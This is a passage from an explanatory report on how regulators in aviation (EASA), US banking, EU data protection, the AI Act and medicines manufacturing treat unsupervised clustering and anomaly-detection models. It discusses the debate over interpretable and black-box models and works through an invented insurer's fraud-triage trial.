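A developer can also calculate bounds for k-means, but these limit how far new items will be from their nearest centre. In the earlier example of sixty people with evenly spaced ages, k-means put its centres at 34.5 and 64.5. New people from the same population will be about as close to those centres as the original sixty were, so the bound would hold even though the ages don't form two groups. It would show that the model generalises, but not that it sorts people correctly.

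EASA's description of unsupervised learning has a similar gap. It describes a cost function that indicates whether the model has "converged to a stable solution". It also describes an algorithm that adjusts the parameters to increase accuracy. But k-means can converge on a division far from the best one, as it did when the lender started with A and C as centres, and accuracy has no obvious meaning without labels. EASA has good reason to be cautious until someone defines what an applicant should measure.

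### Explanations for pilots and for investigators

EASA distinguishes two kinds of explainability, according to who needs the explanation and why. Operational explainability is for pilots, air traffic controllers and others who use the system at work. They need information that helps them anticipate and understand its behaviour in time to act. Development and post-operational explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, who need much more detail about how inputs led to outputs and where the model performs badly.

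Suppose an anomaly detector monitors an aircraft's hydraulic system. A pilot may need to know only that the pressure is unusual, how reliable the warning is and what to do next. An investigator might want each sensor's share of the anomaly score, the nearest examples in the training data and a record of the inputs. A pilot could not use that detail during a landing, but an engineer would need more than the pilot's explanation to repair the model.

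Neither explanation has to account for everything the network computes. The concept paper accepts that developers may not always be able to open the "AI black box" far enough to meet every objective, and it sets separate objectives for reducing the remaining risk. For example, a conventional monitor might disconnect a model whose output falls outside a safe range.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter view than EASA. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it argues that black boxes are unsuitable for safety-critical uses if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. This would exclude many deep networks even if an independent safeguard contained their errors. For a model that only suggests engines for extra inspection, EASA's approach seems more reasonable, because people can test the safeguard even if no one can fully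 explain the network. The association's argument is stronger where no independent safeguard can react in time.

An applicant also has to define the conditions in which the model will work, which EASA calls its operational design domain, and use data that represent them. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay on the next draft of the concept paper, reports that EASA treats this definition as a "proxy" for traceability. An engineer who can't trace an output to a rule can at least show that it arose under conditions for which the developer tested the model. The definition needs to cover software as well as physical conditions such as weather and altitude, because the factory inspection system described earlier began to miss defects after a change in image-resizing software.

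### What has happened to the limit since 2024

EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for turning the guidance into rules, bases this work on Issue 02. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal covers both supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

It is less clear whether unsupervised models still face the tighter limit. EASA told Halldale that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system can be and bars models that keep learning in service, but it didn't distinguish between supervised and unsupervised learning. EASA's summary of the proposal doesn't mention assurance levels. A manufacturer planning to use an unsupervised model above level D should therefore confirm with EASA whether the limit applies before investing in the design.

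Public comments on the proposal closed in March 2026, and EASA had yet to respond to them in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A later proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error), symbolic AI, and systems that operate with a remote human or none. According to the essay on this draft, the required assurance could also be one level lower for systems that make operations safer overall, though not for the most catastrophic failures.

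In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposed that a tool may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. Under the proposal, if people rely on an output without this check, the tool should need qualification in proportion to the risk. This may matter more for clustering and anomaly detection than the previous point, because organisations often use these methods as tools on the ground.

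This distinction is easy to misapply to a ranking. Suppose an anomaly detector scores 10,000 safety reports and analysts read the top 200. Even if they verify every flag, they still rely on the scores to decide that the other 9,800 can wait. If they read all the reports and use the scores only to choose the order, they rely on the detector much less, although a delay could still matter.

### US banking: evidence in proportion to the model's importance

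On 17 April 2026, US banking regulators replaced their main guidance on models, SR 11-7 (2011), with SR 26-2. The new guidance comes from the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering, a common use of anomaly detectors.

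The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. An anomaly score easily fits this definition. A cluster number is less obviously an estimate, but the guidance applies to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, and a bank would find it hard to justify ignoring a clustering model that affects loans.

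Models that produce text or images, and agents that act on their own, are outside its scope. The boundary could be unclear for embeddings, such as when a bank uses a language model only to turn customers' messages into vectors and then clusters the vectors. The clustering step is not generative, but the language model arguably is. Even for tools outside the guidance, the Federal Reserve expects a bank's own risk management to determine suitable controls, so the bank should examine both the language model and the clustering step.

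How much scrutiny a model needs depends largely on its materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output affects the bank's decisions, for example through the size of a loan portfolio. The regulators generally consider models riskier when their purpose is to help a bank meet legal requirements. A clustering model that chooses which customers see a savings advertisement may need little more than a record and some monitoring. The same algorithm needs much more rigorous validation if it helps decide which accounts to examine for money laundering, even if the accounts hold little money.

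As part of validation, reviewers assess a model's conceptual soundness by examining its design, assumptions and data. For some models, they can check whether the underlying theory makes sense. Where that is impractical, the guidance suggests using interpretability measures or comparing the model with others. A bank may therefore be able to use a model that nobody fully understands, because an attribution method or a simpler detector may provide some of the missing evidence.

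Comparing models gives weaker evidence when they share an assumption. Suppose a bank finds that its autoencoder and an isolation forest flag many of the same payments. Both detectors are designed to flag rare payments, so their agreement suggests only that the payments are rare. Comparing the autoencoder's flags with investigators' findings, or with those of a detector that uses different data, would be more informative.

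### Checking outcomes when most outcomes are unknown

Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what later happened. A bank can test a supervised model that predicts missed repayments by waiting to see which customers miss them. This may not be possible with a clustering model, because no later event shows that a customer belonged in group 1. The bank has to choose an outcome that fits how it will use the groups, such as repayment for groups used in lending, and the analysis then tests the model only for that use.

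Like the insurer in the earlier example, a bank that uses an anomaly detector finds fraud mainly in the cases it investigates. Suppose the numbers are also the same, so the detector flags 1,000 of 100,000 payments and 100 of those are fraudulent. To estimate how many frauds the detector missed, the bank investigates a random 1,000 of the 99,000 unflagged payments and finds four frauds.

The best estimate is that the detector missed 396 frauds and caught 20% of the total. But this estimate is based on only four cases, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 110 to 1,010 missed frauds, and the detector may have caught between 9% and 48% of all frauds. The bank has doubled its investigative work to learn this. The calculation also assumes that investigators recognise every fraud they examine, but in money-laundering cases a bank may never learn whether its suspicion was correct.

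Banks generally validate a model before its first use. The Federal Reserve allows exceptions, for instance when there is an urgent business need, but expects the bank to tell those involved about the model's limitations and to consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. A bank could run an unsupervised detector alongside its existing system for a few months without acting on the new scores. This would give the bank some outcomes to analyse before the detector affected any customers.

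A bank that buys a model still needs to validate it. Even if the vendor refuses to disclose its code or training data, the bank should understand the design and check how the model performs for the bank's own purpose.

This guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC has announced a request for information on banks' use of AI, so the guidance may change again.

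### When sorting people triggers European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects the people a model sorts, in any industry. It defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's health, finances, behaviour or similar characteristics. Clustering or scoring people will often count as profiling, even if the algorithm had no labels and nobody knew the groups beforehand.

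Article 22 covers a narrower set of cases. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

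A supermarket that uses clusters to choose which coupons to send is profiling its customers, but a different coupon will rarely affect anyone significantly. A lender that automatically rejects everyone in a cluster called "high risk" falls under Article 22. An insurer whose anomaly score only prompts an investigator to look at a claim may not fall under it, if the investigator really decides what happens. If the investigator almost always follows the score, the review offers little protection.

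An organisation can also fall under Article 22 when another company makes the final decision. In a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender or other business draws strongly on it. A firm that sells clusters or anomaly scores may therefore have duties of its own to the people it groups or scores.

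A cluster assignment is harder to contest than an ordinary classification. If a system wrongly records that a borrower missed a payment, the borrower can show that it was paid. With clustering, there may be no correct group for the borrower to point to. The borrower can still dispute the data or argue that belonging to the group is a poor reason to refuse a loan, and the lender needs a process that can handle both complaints.

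### What "meaningful information" requires

People subject to such decisions can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15 of the GDPR. The Court of Justice explained this phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a 10-euro-a-month contract based on an automated assessment that she was not creditworthy enough.

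The Court held that the organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

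This is feasible for k-means. In the example of the lender's four customers, where income was measured in thousands of euros, A was 25 and earned 30,000 euros. If the centres stayed fixed, A would have joined the other group from the age of 44 with the same income, or at the same age with an income above about 670,000 euros. A could see from these two figures that age decided the grouping. A still wouldn't know why age should affect a loan, but would know what to challenge.

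A surrogate model may not meet the Court's standard, because it imitates the result instead of describing the procedure the lender applied. For example, the lender's surrogate tree put one new applicant in a different group than k-means did. A lender that wants to explain its decisions with a tree would be safer making those decisions with the tree.

An embedding's coordinates rarely mean anything to a reader, so an organisation would have to vary the person's actual data instead, for example by removing one job from a résumé and recalculating the rank. Because many changes are possible, it could easily report one that hides an embarrassing feature, so it needs a fixed procedure for choosing which to report.

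The organisation can't automatically refuse disclosure on the grounds of trade secrets. If it claims that disclosure would reveal them, it has to submit the information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the interests in each case. This helps when a company is withholding an explanation, but neither body can obtain one that the developer has never been able to produce.

### The AI Act and its delayed duties

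Most duties in the EU's AI Act apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that filter job applications, assess people's creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance. A similarity ranking of résumés is therefore likely to be high-risk, as are clusters used to decide on personal loans. The credit category exempts systems for detecting financial fraud, and a private insurer's system for detecting fraudulent claims does not obviously fall into any category. A public agency that uses a similar system to decide whether to withdraw benefits may well be covered.

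Some systems on the list can be exempt from the high-risk class if they do only narrow or preparatory work. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so a lender can't avoid the duties by describing its customer clusters as background information for the staff who make the decisions.

Article 13 requires the provider, usually the developer, to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret and use the output properly. The instructions must include the system's purpose, limitations and level of accuracy. The provider of a clustering model could report how well its groups predict repayments in a new sample, but a lender could not judge the system's accuracy for lending from a silhouette coefficient alone.

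Article 14 requires a system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limitations, resist relying on it automatically, and disregard or override its output. For a clustering model, staff should at least know that a person chose the name "high risk" after the algorithm had formed the group. EASA says more generally in its 2026 conference paper that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough unless that person has a workable role.

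Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems a right to have the organisation that used the system explain its role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right can apply when a person made the final decision. It does not require a full account of the model's internal computation, so an employer that used a model to rank applicants might comply by explaining that the ranking determined who got an interview and identifying which parts of the résumé mattered most.

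The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start applying in August 2026 but have been delayed. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending the Act, and the final version took effect in July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

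The delay clearly affects Articles 13 and 14. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so people may struggle to rely on it before December 2027. Their GDPR rights already apply.

### Medicines: unlabelled training, labelled testing

In July 2025, the European Commission published a draft of Annex 22 for consultation, which would add a section on AI in medicines manufacturing to the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP). The draft covers models that affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In critical uses, it permits only models that stay fixed after testing and always give the same output for the same input, and it excludes generative AI.

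These conditions don't rule out unsupervised learning. K-means with fixed centres always assigns an item to the same group, and an isolation forest gives repeatable scores once its randomly built trees are fixed. A system that formed new clusters every week from the latest batches would not meet them.

The test data requirements are a bigger obstacle. Before testing, the manufacturer has to set criteria at least as demanding as the performance of the process it wants to replace. It then tests the model on independent data with carefully verified labels, for example by having several experts inspect each item. A detector trained only on photographs of good vials could still pass, because the manufacturer can test it on a separate labelled set that includes both good and defective vials. An algorithm could not pass if it sorts vials into groups nobody can define, because there would be no labels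 to verify.

This test is difficult because defects are rare. If a detector finds all of 20 defective vials, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. To show that it misses fewer than 5%, the test needs at least 59 defective vials, and the detector must find them all. The vials should also include the kinds of defect that occur in production, because testing 59 cracked vials would provide little evidence that the detector can find contamination.

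Besides these tests, the draft requires the manufacturer to record which features contributed to the model's decisions, using attribution or heat maps where suitable, and to check that those features make sense. The manufacturer also has to consider retesting after a change to the model, its inputs or the process around it. Both steps could have helped with the inspection system in Kauffmann and colleagues' experiment, where heat maps showed that the detector relied on irrelevant detail, and new image software caused it to miss defects. Manufacturers should check the current version of the annex before relying on details from the 2025 draft.

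### Where the rules agree

Aviation, banking and medicines regulators all expect an organisation to define a model's purpose before testing it, to demand stronger evidence where errors would do more harm, and to keep checking it in use. None of them requires a complete account of every computation. They differ more in what they accept alongside the test results:

| Rules | What the organisation has to provide when the sorting is hard to explain | Separate limit on unsupervised learning? |
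|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Evidence of performance under defined conditions, explanations suited to each user, and safeguards for the remaining risk | Yes |
| Federal Reserve, SR 26-2 | Interpretability measures or comparisons with other models, plus outcomes analysis | No |
| GDPR | An intelligible account of the procedure and principles applied to the person | No |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Instructions, human oversight and, for some decisions, an explanation to the person affected | No |
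| GMP Annex 22, 2025 draft | Tests on labelled data and a review of the features behind the results | No |

The AI Act mentions unsupervised learning in an introductory recital, as one way to train general-purpose models, but attaches no special duty to it. Among these rules, only EASA's guidance restricts a model to less critical uses because it was trained without labels.

An explanation that satisfies one set of rules may not satisfy another, because the rules require explanations for different people. A European bank might convince its own validators with a benchmark and a chart of average feature contributions, but a customer rejected automatically can still ask how the model used her income and age.

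## How an organisation can decide whether to use such a model

A model can comply with every rule that applies to it and still be a poor choice. An organisation first has to decide how much explanation its use of the model requires. Researchers disagree about this, and their arguments mostly concern models with measurable accuracy, so those arguments need some adjustment for models without labels.

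### The argument for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models, usually ones simple enough for people to follow. She objects to the common alternative of explaining a black box with a surrogate model. If the surrogate matched the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box. If it matches in 90% of cases, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and the people given them can't tell which.

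Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score with more than 130 inputs that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. On data from a Florida county, three if-then rules using only age, sex and the number of past offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. Long questionnaires also lead to more typing errors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

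Rudin argues that interpretable models are not generally less accurate than black boxes, at least on tables whose columns have a clear meaning. When she worked to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on the same data. The team gained more by reading the results to find and correct faults in the data. She suggests that regulators could ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task.

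Neither proposal works as written for clustering, because without labels nobody can show that two groupings are equally accurate. For the same reason, nobody can justify a black box in the usual way, by showing that it is more accurate. An organisation that can't measure any benefit from a complex model has little reason to accept its disadvantages, so the lack of labels arguably strengthens the case for a readable model.

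However, a readable model can still produce the wrong groups. The lender in the earlier example could follow every step of k-means, but the groups still depended on whether income was recorded in euros or thousands of euros. For photographs or tissue scans, there may be no useful readable model, because people couldn't interpret a rule about single pixels.

### The argument that reliability is enough

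The philosopher Alex John London took the opposite view in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Explanations can also mislead. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a plausible theory about how breast cancer returns, until clinical trials showed it was false. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) summarises London as arguing that accuracy should come before explainability where people know little about the underlying causes, because less accurate systems harm patients.

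The comparison with medicines holds only if someone can observe the outcome. Doctors don't know why lithium works, but they can see whether a patient's mood becomes more stable. A hospital could test clusters in a similar way, by running a randomised trial of treatment chosen by cluster. It wouldn't need to know anyone's "correct" cluster to do this.

For other uses, the outcome never becomes known. An employer that never hires anyone from one cluster can't see how those people would have performed. It therefore hasn't shown that the model is reliable, and London's argument doesn't support using it. London would also limit each system to the tasks it has been tested for. Evidence that clusters predict how long patients stay in hospital would not justify using them to choose drugs.

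*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* defends interpretability against this kind of argument, on the grounds that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes. Buijsman's objection is harder for London to dismiss. A person usually makes the final decision in high-stakes settings, so a more accurate system improves the outcome only if that person uses it well.

### The argument that it depends on the decision

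In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) argues that only some decisions require an explanation, whoever or whatever makes them. If a bank's fraud detector blocks a card payment, the customer can confirm that she made it, and why the detector flagged it hardly matters. A bank that refuses someone a loan owes them reasons, so he thinks it should not use opaque machine learning for that decision.

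Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, distinguishes outputs that someone can verify from outputs that nobody can. A biopsy can show whether a mole is cancerous, but no comparable test can show that a program picked the best job applicant, because even if the person hired does well, a rejected applicant might have done better. He doesn't think attribution methods solve this problem. He compares them to an outside committee that guesses why a hiring committee chose someone without speaking to its members.

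By this test, an anomaly detector that flags card payments may be acceptable, but a cluster called "high risk" or a ranking of the "best" résumés is much more doubtful. The test is incomplete, though, because checking the flagged payments reveals false alarms but not the frauds the detector missed. Checks can also burden the people involved. A card customer may only have to answer a text message, while an insurance claimant might wait weeks for money to repair a roof.

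The "catch" in the title of Robbins's 2019 paper is that an explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable. He concludes that such a person could program those considerations directly and wouldn't need machine learning. This seems hasty. A fraud investigator may be unable to write a complete set of rules for detecting fraud but still know that needing an interpreter is no reason for suspicion, so an explanation would let her dismiss some bad flags. She would still miss combinations of features that stand in for a protected trait without anyone recognising them, a problem Robbins stresses in his later paper.

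The three positions differ less in practice than in principle. Using an opaque cluster to refuse loans automatically is unacceptable under all three, or under two if the lender has strong evidence from outcomes. If an opaque detector only selects engines for an extra inspection, Robbins would probably accept it, London would want a trial, and Rudin would ask whether a simpler detector finds as many faults.

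### What happens when people review a score

Many organisations respond to these concerns by having a person review the model's output. Experiments Buijsman summarises suggest that this often works badly, and that people can rely on a system too little or too much.

In a 2023 experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, saw the answer of a system that was right 86% of the time, and could then change their own answer. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time, and seeing its answers didn't make them more accurate. Telling people a system's accuracy may not help much either. Yin and colleagues found in 2019 that people agreed with a system 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate.

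Professional recruiters made the opposite mistake. Dell'Acqua asked 181 of them to evaluate 44 job candidates with the help of an AI system. Those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, and spent less time and clicked less. Experience helped recruiters with the weaker system, but experienced recruiters did worse with the better one.

Explanations of a model's outputs do not reliably help people make better decisions. In several experiments, people were shown how much each feature had contributed to an output, or which changes would have altered it, and their decisions improved little or not at all. Robbins cites a 2024 study in which such explanations only confused participants, even though they had advanced knowledge of mathematics and machine learning.

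Explanations seem to work better when they make an answer easier to check. Buijsman cites two studies, by Vasconcelos and colleagues in 2023 and by S. de Jong, Paananen and colleagues in 2025, in which explanations designed for the particular task reduced over-reliance and improved performance. In another experiment, Spatola gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot to help. People who saw only the chatbot's answers relied on it more than those who also saw explanations, and continued to do so after it began to make more mistakes.

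A short training course may not prevent over-reliance. When management consultants used GPT-4 on a business problem that it handled poorly, their answers were 16% worse than those of colleagues working without it. Consultants who had been briefly trained to use GPT-4 did 29% worse.

None of these experiments involved clusters or anomaly scores, and the researchers could generally judge participants against right answers, or at least an agreed standard. Reviewers of unlabelled outputs may never find out that they were wrong, so their habits could be harder to correct. The results still give an organisation good reason to measure how its own reviewers perform.

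Buijsman recommends giving people and models separate tasks, so that a person can explain the final decision without referring to the model. In one of his examples, a system suggests which tests to run on a patient who might have sepsis, and doctors make the diagnosis. In another, a health insurer automatically pays claims with high enough scores and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without the AI's help. Anyone whose claim is rejected can therefore get reasons from the employee who rejected it.

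### Published guidance on choosing a model

In their joint guidance on explaining AI decisions, the ICO, which is the UK's data protection regulator, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advise organisations to first consider the field where a model will be used and its impact on people. Lenders, for example, have to justify credit decisions to a high standard, which largely requires transparent models, while performance testing carries more weight in medicine.

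The type of data also matters. The ICO advises against black boxes for data about people's behaviour or social characteristics, because of the risk of discrimination. It is more willing to accept them for biological or physical data, such as protein structures. It treats unconventional data, such as readings from a phone's motion sensor, like social data when used to support decisions about individuals. An organisation that uses location data in a credit score should be able to explain what the location is supposed to say about the borrower.

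Before using a black box, an organisation should consider its risks, confirm that its staff can manage it responsibly, and find explanation tools that suit the use. It should also record why it chose the model. Some banks and insurers use a readable model for customers and run an opaque "challenger" beside it to compare the two or find useful features. The ICO accepts this if the firms document it, but they must treat the challenger as a core model once its results influence actual decisions.

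This guidance is not a statutory code. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changes UK law on automated decisions, so an organisation should check for a newer version of the guidance before relying on its details.

The ICO's guidance is less helpful for unsupervised models. It classifies eleven techniques as broadly interpretable and four as black boxes, but none of them is a clustering or anomaly-detection method. By analogy, an anomaly detector based on nearest neighbours might count as interpretable, because k-nearest neighbours is on the first list, and an isolation forest might count as a black box, because random forests are on the second. The ICO also tells organisations to measure performance and document their test data, but doesn't explain how to do this when there are no correct answers to compare the results with.

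The UK Statistics Authority's *Ethical considerations in the use of Machine Learning for research and statistics* advises researchers to explain in plain language why they chose an opaque method over a readable one. It also advises them to state why they believe their conclusions are valid, what "valid" means for their use, and where that validity ends. An analyst who uses a model to cluster customers, for example, would have to say whether she claims to have found separate types of customer or only a convenient way to divide them.

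The UK Statistics Authority also recommends an audit trail of human decisions and "challenge sessions" with independent colleagues. Both suit clustering, where the choice of units or the name given to a group can matter more than the algorithm. But the advice is for researchers and statisticians, and it doesn't mention unsupervised models or explain how someone could appeal against a decision based on one.

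The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", organisations should document any risks that they can't or won't measure, which for an unsupervised fraud detector would include the number of frauds it misses. Under "manage", they should decide whether a system achieves its purpose and whether to proceed, and give someone the means and responsibility to switch it off. The framework leaves the level of acceptable risk to each organisation and has no separate tests for models trained without labels.

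### A procedure for deciding

These sources can be combined into seven steps. No single source gives the whole sequence, and the table marks anything that goes beyond the sources as "synthesis".

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. State the decision and who bears the cost of an error | ICO, Robbins |
| 2. Classify the model's role as exploration, triage or decision | Synthesis, drawing on Buijsman |
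| 3. Ask whether a readable model or newly collected labels would do | Rudin and ICO for readable models; synthesis for labels |
| 4. Set the evidence required for that role before seeing any results | Synthesis, drawing on the UK Statistics Authority |
| 5. Run a trial in which the output affects nobody | London for the need to test the use; synthesis for the design |
| 6. Assign review, appeal and monitoring | Buijsman, NIST |
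| 7. Write down when to refuse or withdraw the model | NIST for the power to stop; synthesis for the conditions |

The role matters because the same output can need very different evidence:

- **Exploration** means that the output only suggests something to study. The organisation needs a record of its choices and a check that the groups are stable, and it should not treat anyone differently because of them.
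- **Triage** means that the output determines who or what gets attention first. The organisation needs outcomes for flagged items and for a random sample of unflagged ones, a comparison with its present method, and flag rates for different groups of people.
- **Decision** means that the output largely determines what happens to someone. The organisation needs evidence about the effects of the action itself, error rates for different groups, and reasons that the person can challenge.

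An organisation should classify a model's role by how staff use its output rather than by its official description. If investigators reject nearly every claim that a detector flags, the detector's role is decision-making. A ranking can also have two roles at once. When an employer interviews the top twenty applicants, the ranking is triage for those twenty but a decision for everyone below them, because nobody looks at their applications.

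*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, supports treating these roles differently. It finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes in medicine, but not against all medical systems that lack explanations.

The process may end at step 3. If an organisation can collect enough labels, a supervised model will be easier to test. If twenty rules written by staff find as much as the clusters do, the organisation doesn't need the clusters. If it can't say in step 4 what result would count as failure, it isn't ready to run a trial.

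### One insurer's fraud flags

Suppose the insurer from the earlier example receives 100,000 claims a year and can investigate 1,000. Its investigators currently choose claims using rules that staff wrote years ago, and the fraud team proposes using an isolation forest instead. The figures and thresholds below are invented.

An insurer, for example, might want to decide which claims to investigate before paying. If it flags an honest claim, the claimant waits longer and may have to answer intrusive questions. If it misses a fraud, the insurer loses money and other customers eventually pay higher premiums.

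The model's role here is triage, provided that investigators judge the flagged claims for themselves. The insurer pays unflagged claims without an investigation, so for those claims the score is in effect a decision to pay. Paying a claim by mistake doesn't harm the claimant.

**Alternatives.** A supervised model would need labelled claims, which would be expensive to obtain. If 0.5% of claims are fraudulent, investigating 2,000 random claims would find only about ten frauds, too few to train a good model. Past investigations provide more labels, but only for the kinds of claim that the old rules picked out. The organisation could instead use a readable score that adds up one term per feature, based on how rare the claim's value for that feature is.

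The problem described earlier is easy to see in the readable score, where needing an interpreter counts for more than an altered invoice. The insurer removes the columns for interpreters, country of birth and preferred language from both models before going further.

The insurer writes down three conditions that the evidence must meet. A new method must find clearly more fraud per investigation than the old rules. It must not flag any recorded group more than 1.5 times as often as everyone else. The isolation forest must also clearly outperform the readable score, because it is harder to explain. This last condition is Rudin's test, with confirmed frauds in place of labels.

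**The trial.** For a year, both models score every claim, but investigators keep using the old rules and never see the scores. The insurer handles claims as usual. Afterwards, a separate team reviews copies of 400 files chosen at random from each method's top 1,000, without knowing which method selected them:

| Method | Files reviewed | Frauds found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rules | 400 | 16 | 4.0% |
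| Readable score | 400 | 38 | 9.5% |
| Isolation forest | 400 | 40 | 10.0% |

The readable score outperformed the old rules by 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 9 if the samples are treated as independent. On the same assumption, the isolation forest outperformed the readable score by half a point, with an interval of about −4 to 5, so the trial gives no good reason to prefer the isolation forest.

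The readable score flags 60 of the 5,000 claimants who need an interpreter (1.2%) and 940 of the others (1.0%), which is within the limit. The team also reviews 1,000 randomly chosen files that no method flagged and finds four frauds. This suggests the insurer probably still misses more fraud than it catches, though the sample is too small to show how much more.

Even with the better score, about 905 of the 1,000 people flagged each year will be honest. The insurer pays flagged claims after ten working days unless an investigator has found specific evidence of fraud. It shows investigators what to check, such as an invoice total that differs from the repairer's records, but not the score, because explanations seem most useful when they make checking easier.

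The insurer also mixes 200 randomly chosen unflagged claims into the investigators' work each year. These help it estimate what the score misses, and they make it harder for investigators to assume that every file is suspicious. The insurer can refuse a claim only on evidence in the file, and an employee outside the fraud team hears appeals.

The insurer will return to the old rules if fewer than 4% of flagged claims prove fraudulent over six months, if any group's flag rate exceeds the limit without a matching difference in confirmed fraud, or if investigators start refusing claims just because the system flagged them. It will repeat the trial after any major change to the claim form or software. The head of claims, who doesn't manage the fraud team, can suspend the score at any time.

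The insurer adopts the readable score for triage for one year and rejects the isolation forest. It may keep the forest as a challenger, but the ICO's advice on core models would apply as soon as investigators saw its results. The choice would have been harder if the forest had found 80 frauds in its 400 files. An opaque model might then have been acceptable for triage, because investigators can check each flag and more of their visits would go to dishonest claimants.

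### If the same score denied claims automatically

Now suppose the insurer wants to save the cost of investigations by automatically refusing the 1,000 claims with the highest scores. The model and the data are the same, but about 905 honest people would lose money the insurer owes them. The insurer would be using the score to decide claims rather than to choose which ones to investigate, and the evidence from the trial is no longer enough.

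Suppose the insurer would tolerate at most one honest claimant among every 100 it refuses. To show with 95% confidence that it meets this standard, it would need a random sample of 299 refusals with no honest claimants. In the trial, more than 90% of the flagged claims were honest. Raising the threshold might reduce this share, but the 1,000 highest-scoring claims each year contain only about 95 frauds. Even if the insurer could separate the frauds perfectly from the honest claims, it would take more than three years to collect 299 frauds, and fraudsters might have changed their methods by then.

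Even if the insurer could tell a claimant exactly which features raised her score, those features would only show that her claim is unusual, which isn't a good reason to refuse it. Under Robbins's test, a refusal requires a justification that the score can't provide. European data protection law also restricts such refusals when no person reviews them.

Without investigations, the insurer would also lose its main source of evidence. It would learn about mistakes mostly from people who appealed, and some honest claimants would give up instead. If it recorded every uncontested refusal as a fraud, the score would appear far more accurate than it is.

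The insurer should therefore refuse this use, even though it approved the same score for triage. It could instead automate approvals, like the health insurer that Buijsman describes, by paying low-scoring claims at once and leaving every refusal to a person. It would then bear the cost of most errors itself, and could estimate that cost by investigating a random sample of the claims it paid.
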